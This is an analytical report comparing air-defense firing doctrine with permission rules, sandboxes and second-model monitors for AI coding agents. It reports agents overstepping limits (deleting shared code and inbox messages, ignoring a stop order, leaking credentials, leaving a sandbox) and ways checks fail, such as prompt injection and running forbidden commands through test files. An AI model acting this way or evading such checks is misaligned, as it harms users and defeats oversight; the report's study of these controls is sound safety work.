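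Prim-Read planning assumes that the attacker knows the complete firing schedule before deciding how many missiles to send. Washburn says the method is "probably a mistake" if the attacker doesn't know the schedule. It treats equal targets equally, while a defender who can keep its plan secret may do better by abandoning half of them. *Some Comparisons among the Prim-Read Firing Doctrine and Two Others* (Saunders, 1970) compares Prim-Read with doctrines that hedge against an attacker who can do enough damage with the missiles that get through before the interceptors run out.

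### Recent models and what their attackers know

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, criticize three planning tools then in American service because none considered how an enemy would respond to the defenses. Their own program, JOINT DEFENDER, places ships and batteries on the assumption that the attacker will see them and then choose the worst possible attack. If $x$ is the defender's plan, $y$ the attacker's and $D$ the expected damage, it solves

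$$\min_x \max_y D(x,y)$$

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In the basic version, the attacker sees both the positions and the interceptors committed to each possible attack. Brown and colleagues also tested how much the defender gains by hiding some of this. In a hypothetical North Korean attack, the expected damage, measured in target value, was:

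| What the attacker sees | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| No defense exists | 829.9 |
| Positions and interceptor commitments | 456.1 |
| Positions only | 394.4 |
| Positions on land, but no ships | 355.5 |
| Nothing, although a full defense exists | 152.2 |

The last figure exaggerates what secrecy alone could achieve, because it assumes that the attacker plans as if there were no defense while the defender knows exactly which attack is coming. If the defender chose placements at random and the attacker knew the odds, the figure would fall between 152.2 and 456.1. Brown and colleagues also say that completely hiding ships and launch sites is impossible, and that the values they assigned to targets are arbitrary.

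In newer models, the defender can commit to probabilities instead of positions. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) gives each target a probability of coverage. With $M$ identical resources and no other restrictions, any set of probabilities between 0 and 1 is possible if they add up to at most $M$. For example, with five interceptors and ten equal targets, each target has a coverage probability of 0.5. The attacker can know these probabilities without knowing which targets are protected on a particular night.

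Unequal assets need unequal odds. Suppose one perfect interceptor must protect either a town worth 10 or a power station worth 6, and one perfect missile is coming. If the attacker can see the interceptor at the town, the power station is lost. If the defender instead covers the town with probability $q$, the best $q$ makes both targets equally attractive:

$$10(1-q) = 6q, \qquad q = 0.625$$

The expected loss is then 3.75 whichever target the attacker chooses, compared with 6 under the best visible placement.

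Other recent work gives the attacker a smaller role. The threats in the auction method by Mammadov and colleagues don't respond to the defense, although their literature review mentions a three-level game for placing launchers against anticipated attacks. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026) divides the area around a target into sectors so that each defender faces at most one attacker. It then calculates the best steering for both attacker and defender in each one-on-one pursuit. The guarantee of at most one attacker per defender holds only under certain conditions, and it can't hold if the attackers outnumber the defenders.

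### Secrecy, frequent changes and referral to a person

Secrecy helps the defender only until the attacker learns what is hidden, and the attacker can learn from radar transmissions, visible ships and every launch. Strauch assumes that the defender can move interceptors faster than the attacker can gather and use intelligence about them. Secrecy can also keep information from friendly units. Before the Gettysburg shootdown, the night's briefing failed to reach every unit, and stricter secrecy would make such gaps more likely.

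Frequent rule changes make an attacker's old intelligence less useful, but they also make friendly pilots' knowledge out of date. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft cross an area each night and 2% of pilots miss any change to the corridors. About four aircraft would then fly outside the corridors on the first night after a change, so changing the corridors nightly instead of monthly would cause about four such errors every night instead of once a month. Planners can quickly test each new rule on old recordings, but crews can't rehearse a new rule every day.

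Referring odd cases to a person helps against tricks that the rule's author didn't foresee, but it also gives the attacker a reason to create odd cases. The three operators in the Golden Dome example could judge only 36 tracks in a minute, so 300 strange-looking decoys would overwhelm them. The system then needs a default rule for the tracks that nobody has judged, and the attacker can learn it like any other rule. Firing by default uses up interceptors on decoys, while holding fire can let an armed drone get through among them.

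When possible, a defender does better to see where the missiles are going before choosing which assets to protect. If the defender in the earlier example could wait and then use its five interceptors to protect any of the ten assets, the attacker could destroy only five, even with full knowledge of the rule. *Value of area defense impact-point prediction in a two-layer defense* finds that predicting where warheads will land can more than double the number an attacker needs. Waiting requires long-range interceptors and enough time, and maneuvering missiles can remove the advantage.

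Deception can also help the defender. Strauch combines mobile interceptors with empty launch sites that the attacker can't tell from occupied ones. Bracken and Brooks (1983), in *Attack and Defense of ICBMs Deceptively Based*, also study missiles hidden this way. But empty sites cost money and make it harder for arms-control inspectors to count the real missiles without learning where they are.

### Random choice and review by commanders

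Random choice has the clearest theoretical benefit, and security planners at Los Angeles International Airport have used similar game-theory models to allocate resources. Its main drawback is that the defender's own commanders can no longer tell from the rule what the system will do in a given engagement.

In the example with the town and the power station, the town should be undefended on 37.5% of nights. That averages 7.5 nights out of 20, but anything from 4 to 11 would be normal. If a software fault left the town undefended too often, a commander might need weeks to notice. Testing also takes longer, because a single run can show what a fixed rule does in a given case, but checking that a system acts 30% of the time, to within five percentage points, takes about 320 runs.

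If the software logs every random draw, an investigator can replay the decision exactly after an attack and distinguish bad luck from a fault. But a commander also needs to know beforehand that every possible draw is acceptable.

There are 252 ways to place five interceptors among ten assets. A computer can list them all, but a commander can't think carefully about each. The commander could instead approve just two plans, one defending assets 1 to 5 and the other defending assets 6 to 10, and choose between them by coin toss. Each asset still has a 50% chance of being defended, so the expected loss is still five. Two plans are easy to review, but they make a leak more damaging. An attacker who spots one interceptor knows the whole plan and can destroy seven assets. If all 252 placements are in use, spotting one interceptor raises the expected loss only to about 5.4.

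Human preferences can also make a defense predictable. Brown and colleagues found that planners are comfortable with a tool they can control, so JOINT DEFENDER lets them fix a platform in a chosen position. If a commander always defends asset 1, the attacker can learn that too, and the expected loss again rises to about 5.4. The exception may be justified if asset 1 is a hospital, but many exceptions would make the random plan predictable again.

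A reasonable compromise is to exclude random choice from the rules that protect friendly forces and civilians. Identification criteria, corridors and no-fire areas should stay consistent so that pilots can rely on them and reviewers can test them. Commanders can approve a set of plans for which assets receive the scarce interceptors, and one can be chosen at random. Someone still has to accept responsibility for the probabilities, and may have to explain to a town's residents why it was undefended when it was attacked.

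## Approving each action or setting permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent can wait for an answer, so its user could study each action for as long as necessary. The crew near Gaza cannot do this, because a rocket keeps flying while the operator thinks. But studying every action is difficult because one agent can make hundreds of requests in a working day, nearly all of them harmless.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

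### One request and the rule check

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a request that names a tool and the file, and an ordinary program carries out the request. That program can check the request against permission rules first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a check of this kind, which sits between the agent and its tools. Yan's labels for the rules are "allow", "ask" and "never". If several rules match, the strictest applies:

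$$\text{decision} = \max(\text{decisions of all matching rules}), \qquad \text{allow} < \text{ask} < \text{never}$$

If no rule matches, the program asks the user.

Suppose a user wants an agent to repair a faulty test in an online shop's software, under some invented rules:

| Request | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test | Reading in the project folder: allow | The program carries it out |
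| Correct the test | Editing in the project folder: allow | The program carries it out |
| Read the customer list in the same folder | Reading in the project folder: allow. Customer data: ask | The user decides |
| Install an extra software package | None | The user decides |
| Post the results on a public website | Sending data outside: never | The program refuses |

After a refusal, the agent can look for another way to do the task. In its automatic mode, Claude Code prompts the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session.

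The check on an agent's actions has to be outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text given to the model, and no program blocked the deletions when the model didn't follow it.

### Limits on files, sites, money and data

The broadest limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved sites. Both limits are necessary because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out any secret it can read if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and reach the network if it had open access to files. The operating system enforces both limits,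 so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes stricter isolation for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folder the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Many office workers can't judge a technical command, so the boundary doesn't depend on their approval. The user can also make the folder read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them.

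Limits on totals protect against rules with bad criteria. Suppose a rule lets an agent buy anything under \$50 without asking, and the agent mistakenly orders the same \$49 part 200 times. The rule allows every order, for a total of \$9,800. A daily limit of \$200 would stop the agent after four orders. The limit of eight interceptors in the invented engagement rule served the same purpose.

Researchers have also designed formal policy languages for such rules. In Yan's summary, Progent uses symbolic rules about a tool and its arguments, so a rule could allow payments to only one supplier. AgentBound attaches a list of permissions to each server that offers tools. MiniScope builds on the levels of access that online services already define. Formal rules are easy to test because they give the same answer every time, but the people who write them have to think in technical units that most users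 don't know.

To bridge this gap, Yan's program uses a language model that labels each tool with its everyday consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, its main label agreed with human labels 90% of the time, and its complete set of labels 69% of the time. Some of these tools were chosen because they were difficult. Still, a rule against deleting doesn't protect against a tool that the program fails to recognize as able to delete.

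### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

A better test plants a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the text of one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

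The testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers doing real work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its product. But even if people actually caught dangerous commands at three times the reported rate, most would still get through.

The same users are more careful with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. A plan describes something the user understands and cares about, while a permission request is often a line of code with no obvious connection to the goal.

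Two independent surveys found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put questions about permission requests to 107 software practitioners:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, only slightly lower than the 67% among the others. This is a serious gap in oversight because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

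Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several risky types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people are probably less careful than they say.

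People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The second approach is a kind of supervised automatic mode. The figures don't measure whether users interrupt the right steps.

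### What 400 requests a day cost

If an agent makes 400 requests a day and its user spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes

$$400 \times 30 \text{ s} = 12{,}000 \text{ s} = 200 \text{ minutes}$$

Few people will spend three hours and twenty minutes a day approving an AI agent's requests. At three seconds per request, the task takes only 20 minutes, but three seconds is hardly enough to read a command.

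A sandbox removes most permission requests, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions that stay inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut requests by 84%. OpenAI also has a second model review the remaining requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

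Applying both companies' ratios to the 400 requests gives a rough idea of the savings:

| Arrangement | Requests to the user per day | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 400 | 200 minutes |
| Sandbox | 64 | 32 minutes |
| Sandbox and second model | About one every four days | 8 seconds on average |

Users may also check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Suppose one of the day's requests is dangerous and is equally likely to come at any point. If the user catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, roughly as the paid testers did, the chance of catching it is 6.5% with 400 requests and 14% with 64. This assumes that the number of requests caused the decline in detection, and that the sandbox doesn't let the dangerous action do harm without asking the user first.

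### When one rule passes everything

A user who approves carelessly still has some chance of noticing a problem that recurs. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful requests of the same kind, and the user catches each with the testers' probability of 13.6%. About 17 get through, but the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.864^{20} \approx 95\%$$

After that, the user knows something is wrong. If a permission rule allows this kind of action, all 20 get through and no one receives a request that could raise suspicion. The 95% is too optimistic, because someone who has approved a command once is likely to approve it again, but even a much lower chance is better than none.

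Rules this broad are common. A developer who tires of approving small Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python". Since a Python script can delete files, read passwords or contact any website, the rule allows practically everything. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules like the one for Python. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about a quarter or about half of active users had removed most of their protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI had also allowed every Python command.

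Users often create such rules by accident. OpenAI explains that Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second choice takes no longer than the first, but it creates a permission rule without the testing and review that an engagement rule should get. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to allow precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, because broad rules can remove the boundary they are part of. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest rules, though Anthropic admits that its list of them will always be incomplete.

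A rule that looks narrow can also be too broad. Claude Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this service to steal a user's files. The program had applied the rule correctly, but the rule allowed every use of the service, including uses Cowork didn't need. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose account each connection used.

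### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Yan compared three ways of controlling an AI agent, with 113 participants who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach). One group reviewed each action for approval, a second left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules beforehand for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

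The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3 to 26). Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group passed automatically, so overly permissive rules do not explain the result. People approved the other 133 when asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule.

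"Ask" was often a sensible answer, however, because three of the four categories contained both actions that the task required and actions that went too far. A rule against all deletion, for example, would have blocked necessary work, while a rule always allowing it would have permitted overreach. Only the private information category could have been set to "never" without blocking necessary work, because both of its actions were overreach. The experiment is therefore a better test of four broad categories than of well-drawn rules. It also doesn't explain why people who received a request under their own "ask" rule approved more overreach than people who were asked about every action.

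Responses collected by Salerno and colleagues suggest where firmer rules would suit most people. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Deletion is harder to settle in advance, because 69.2% were less likely to allow it but only 23.4% ruled it out completely.

### A second model as the judge

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The program carries out some requests at once, such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes. It sends riskier requests to a second model, which first makes a quick decision that favors blocking. If that decision is to block, the model checks the request again with more careful reasoning.

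Adding the second stage makes the system more convenient but less safe. On 10,000 real requests from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both together blocked 0.4%. For a developer whose agent makes 400 such requests a day, mistaken refusals would fall from 34 to one or two. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 30%.

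The second model receives the user's messages and the requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because these may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite shared history.

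Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in automatic mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's second-model check. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with no check running, so there were almost no successful attacks for a check to prevent. The OpenAI results are better evidence for automatic checks, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without restrictions. The restricted mode, which includes a sandbox, cut that rate by about 70%. The attacks had been tuned on an older Anthropic model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

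Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. These sessions are closer to real work than a test with a planted command, but a model graded the harm, and users who chose automatic mode may have given their agents different tasks.

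A model that judges by the user's intentions fails when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had given the instructions, the leak appeared to be what the user wanted. Only a fixed limit on which files the agent could read or where it could send data would have helped.

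OpenAI's check has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't cover what the main agent does inside its sandbox. According to OpenAI, the agent works there under the same limits as before, and the second model replaces the user only in reviewing requests to go beyond them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its purpose could make such a request look harmless, or do damage without leaving the sandbox. Their testers also misled the second model into approving commands.

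### Comparing the tests

The main results come from four different tests, so only rows that share a test can be compared fairly. The percentages for Yan's study are calculated from the 148 overreaching actions and the reported differences between groups.

| Who or what decides | Test | Dangerous or overreaching actions stopped | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's second model, early version | 52 real cases | 83% | 0.4% of harmless requests refused |
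| Claude Code's second model, later version | 1,053 planted commands | 89% | Not reported for this test |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 commands | 13.6% | Not reported for this test |
| Codex's second model | Artificial cases of agents going too far | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests refused, some of them rightly |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 7 actions in a simulated day | About 60% | Low, since agents completed most required actions |
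| Yan's second model | The same 7 actions | About 54% | Low |
| Yan's participants, with their own rules | The same 7 actions | About 40% | Low |

People did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that Yan's participants faced only 18 actions, described in everyday language, while Anthropic's paid testers saw technical commands during other work. Per-action approval may be useful for a few decisions that the user can understand, even though it fails as a filter for hundreds of commands.

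In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the second model missed. Having both check every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the user would have had to spend time on every one.

None of these tests compares how many whole tasks an agent finishes with and without the check. Anthropic reports that business users of automatic mode deliver about 25% more code contributions, but people who adopt it early may have been more productive anyway. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals, which suggests that a mistaken refusal often does little harm.

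The scores also depend on who designed the attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created artificial attacks on Claude Code and shared some of them with Anthropic, which strengthened the second model in response. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%. The model also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. An attacker who can keep trying would still look for the attacks it misses.

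### Where agents exceeded their authority

Anthropic's 2026 publications and Yan's paper describe several cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized or a boundary failed. Anthropic attributes the first three in the table to models taking too much initiative. Each also suggests that a rule was missing, although this is partly a matter of judgment because the descriptions are brief.

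| What happened | What was wrong with the rules |
|---|---|
| An agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of code | Missing: no rule required consent for deleting shared work |
| An agent uploaded an engineer's access credentials to an internal computer cluster | Missing: no rule limited where credentials could go |
| An agent tried to alter a database in live use | Missing: no rule separated live systems from test systems |
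| Claude Cowork's approved connections let files leave | Badly drawn: the rule approved a whole service |
| An agent deleted messages from a researcher's inbox | Not enforced: the limit was only an instruction to the model |
| A Claude model left its sandbox to complete a task | Not enforced: the boundary did not hold |
| Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had accepted the project as trustworthy | Not enforced in time: the check came too late |

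Better supervision would not have fixed most of these problems, because users can't refuse an action they are never asked to approve. In the last case, the harm could occur before the program first prompted the user.

Anthropic also reports three cases in which its second model stopped an agent. One agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. Another was about to shut down a large number of other people's computing jobs. A third was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule that let the agent set up access would have allowed either role, unless the rule listed the permitted ones. The second model could block the wrong role because it compared the agent's request with what the user had asked for.

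## Whether air-defense rules are a model for bounded AI agents

A rule listing the permitted roles would have kept the billing agent to read-only access. The argument for controlling bounded AI agents (agents with one limited task) by such rules, as officers control an automatic battery, goes like this:

1. The task is narrow.
2. The permitted actions are few.
3. People can rehearse the rules before relying on them.
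4. People can halt the system.
5. Therefore, approving each action adds little safety.

### The premises in air defense

Iron Dome's original task, stopping unguided rockets, was narrow. Patriot's task was broader than its software could handle. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "brittle", meaning it couldn't deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. Its Safeguard logic suited the edge of space, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Whether a task is narrow therefore depends on what else is in the sky, so commanders have to check again in each new war.

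A battery is permitted only a few actions. It can fire or hold fire, and it can choose an interceptor. A solver may compare billions of plans, but every plan is made up of these actions, so a cap of eight interceptors limits them all. Even so small a set of actions can do serious harm, because firing can kill a pilot.

Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command as a model of rehearsal. Its warnings can go out within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement, under rules that its officers wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. If a rule handles 3,000 launches without an error, error rates above one in 1,000 become implausible. Such a record is good evidence for siren rules, although Itach's soldiers still decided some borderline cases themselves. It is weaker evidence for interceptor rules, because a false launch can destroy an airliner,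 whereas a false siren only sends people to a shelter unnecessarily. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the same discipline for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, but these have no record of real launches to rehearse against.

The premise that people can halt the system is the weakest. A Patriot operator can stop an engagement and even abort a missile in flight. But Hawley writes that automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", meaning points where a crew could influence the software's choices without taking over completely. He concludes that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is "de facto" fully automated.

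The claim that approval adds little has better support. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and describes a case where human control makes an accident more likely. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands stay off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably. In its manual, the Navy tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" and watch closely.

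Air defense varies more than a catapult launch, though, which is almost the same every time. The Patriot crews of 2003 added little safety by approving shots, but that doesn't show the software's rules were good enough to use without crew approval.

### The premises for AI agents

An agent given a narrow task still runs on a general model, and many of its tools are general too. A tool that runs commands is a single entry on a list of permissions, but it allows almost anything. The developer therefore determines how many actions an agent can take by choosing its tools. An agent that can only issue refunds of up to \$20 has very few possible actions, but giving the same model a command line adds more than anyone can list.

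Rehearsal is easier for agents in one respect, since a developer can run them thousands of times on copies of real files without endangering anyone. But the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and the results apply only to the model tested, not to one a company later switches to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a deployed version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for use.

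Most agents can also wait, and stopping one doesn't leave a missile in flight. But someone has to notice the problem, and an agent that works through the night may have nobody watching it. Even when someone is watching, problems are hard to notice if the automation usually works. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which investigators found that the driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

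How much human approval helps depends on what the person has to approve. Anthropic's paid testers saw technical commands, and without their review about 16% more dangerous commands would get through. Yan's participants judged a few actions described in everyday language, and without their review two and a half times as much overreach would get through.

The two fields differ on the conditions that make advance rules work:

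| Condition | Automatic air defense | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the action set | Fire, hold fire, choose an interceptor | Almost anything a computer user can do |
| Clarity of the goal | Protect listed assets | Often one sentence that leaves much unsaid |
| Range of situations | Objects in the air over one area | Any file, message or web page |
| Quality of feedback | Sensors soon show whether the object is gone, but not what it would have done | A test shows whether code runs, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months |
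| Reversibility | None after a hit | Good for most edits, poor for payments and sent messages |
| Opponents | Enemies who study the rules, but pay for every missile | Attackers who plant text and can retry cheaply |
| Routes the rule writers didn't foresee | Unusual choices from a fixed list | New combinations of permitted steps |

Agents' actions are easier to reverse, and agents have more time to wait for an answer. Most of the other conditions make air defense easier to control by rules. The most important difference is probably that an agent has more ways to reach its goal that nobody foresaw.

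### A solver and an agent that plans

A weapon-assignment solver is a fixed optimizer, which searches a set of options that people have defined. It can still surprise them, as when Kauderer's software chose a ship twice as far from the target as another. But the solver's output is always a number of interceptors of each type for each threat. If a planner forbids a pairing by setting $x_{ij} = 0$, that pairing appears in no plan.

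A planning agent chooses its own sequence of steps, and one step can change what a later step does. Suppose the rules let a coding agent edit files in the project folder and run the project's tests, but forbid every other command. Together, these two harmless-looking permissions let the agent run almost any program, because the tests are files in the folder and the agent can write any code into them. A model doesn't have to be hostile to do this, since an agent trying hard to fix a bug may discover that a forbidden command works from inside a test.

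An agent allowed 20 kinds of action over ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, too many for a reviewer to check. A weapon-assignment solver may have far more plans to choose from, but a limit on weapon-target pairings applies to all of them. The comparable limits for an agent are those on what it can reach, whatever sequence of actions it takes. For example, a sandbox with no internet connection stops data from leaving whether the agent uses an ordinary command or one hidden in a test.

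### An agent that blocks suspicious traffic

Network defense comes closer to air defense than most office work does, because an attacker may do damage before a person can answer. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to protect its three public servers from people who try to guess customers' passwords. The shop might write this rule:

> From Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 08:00, the agent may block outside internet addresses from reaching the three servers. It has no other tool. Each block expires after 15 minutes. The agent may make at most 20 blocks an hour, and it may not block the payment company or the shop's own offices. It refers a suspicious address to the technician on duty if a customer is logged in from it, if it seems to need a longer block, or if the agent has already made 20 blocks that hour. A separate program enforces these limits. It also logs the traffic the agent based its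 decisions on, every block and referral, and the versions of the model and the rule. The agent cannot edit the log.

On Saturday night, 300 addresses each start trying ten passwords a second. A technician who took 30 seconds to approve each block would need ten minutes to block 20 of them, and the twentieth would have tried 6,000 passwords by then. The agent can block 20 within seconds and refer the rest. The technician then has one decision to make about the whole attack, such as whether to close the login page for an hour, which is much easier than judging 280 separate requests.

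The limits also cap the damage from mistakes. Even if every block is wrong, the agent can make at most 1,240 over the 62 hours, each lasting 15 minutes. The attacker can type instructions for the model into the username field, which the agent reads as part of the traffic. If the model follows them, it can waste its blocks or make none, but it has no tool for reading customer data or changing the rule. The shop still needs an ordinary limit on password attempts in case the agent does nothing.

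The limit of 20 addresses is badly chosen, because mobile phone companies often route hundreds of customers through one address, so blocking 20 could affect thousands of people. An attacker could misbehave from a shared address until the agent blocks everyone who uses it. A cap on the number of recent customers affected would be better. The shop could find this error by running the agent on last month's traffic with the blocking tool disconnected, but only if somebody thought to count customers.

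Now suppose the shop uses the same model as an office agent that answers email, edits documents and orders supplies:

| Part of the rule | Does it carry over to the office agent? |
|---|---|
| Area | Partly. The shop can list folders and accounts, but an email can go to anyone. |
| Action limits | Partly. A spending cap works, but a single message can reveal a secret. |
| Expiry | Only for the permission. A sent email doesn't undo itself after 15 minutes. |
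| Referral | Poorly. A logged-in customer is easy to define, but an email that needs a second look is not. |
| Log | Yes, although a log of leaked data doesn't bring the data back. |

Under the network rule, both the permission and its effects expire, so a mistake does little harm and the shop can tolerate quite a few. A battery's permission to fire also expires, but its shots can't be undone. Judged by this condition, the network agent is a better candidate for advance rules than the battery they are modeled on. The office agent is a good candidate only for work that someone can undo, such as drafting replies without sending them.

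### Missile defense in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute over whether a general-purpose model could be controlled by such rules became public. The usage policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted the model to be available for "all lawful uses". Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the talks, asked Anthropic whether, if missiles were flying toward the United States, its policy would prevent Claude from helping to stop them.

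The two sides disagree about how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, cites people familiar with the administration who say Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. A defense official gave a similar version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), which places the meeting in January. Michael, in a sworn statement, dates it to 4 December 2025 and says the Pentagon would have had to call in real time for an exception. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defense.

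Michael's later account partly supports the company. In a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled that Anthropic had offered exceptions for his missile example and for drone swarms. The two stories may describe different stages of the talks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but the public record doesn't establish what Amodei said in December.

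A phone call during the attack would be a very poor form of per-action approval, since Michael's scenario leaves 90 seconds and the company couldn't see the attack. A written exception would work more like an engagement rule. Michael rejected exceptions too, because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. That is a fair objection to controlling a general-purpose model with a list of cases, but a much weaker one to a rule for missile defense alone, where the use is known. Unlike an automatic battery, the usage policy had no software to enforce its limits. According to the court, the policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

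The disagreement about reliability is narrower than it first seems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objects that today's leading AI models aren't reliable enough and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. Michael told the podcast that automatic interception would be low-risk because it happens in space, against something that is attacking. His argument is close to the case for Safeguard's automatic logic, and it is reasonable as long as the software can recognize an attack.

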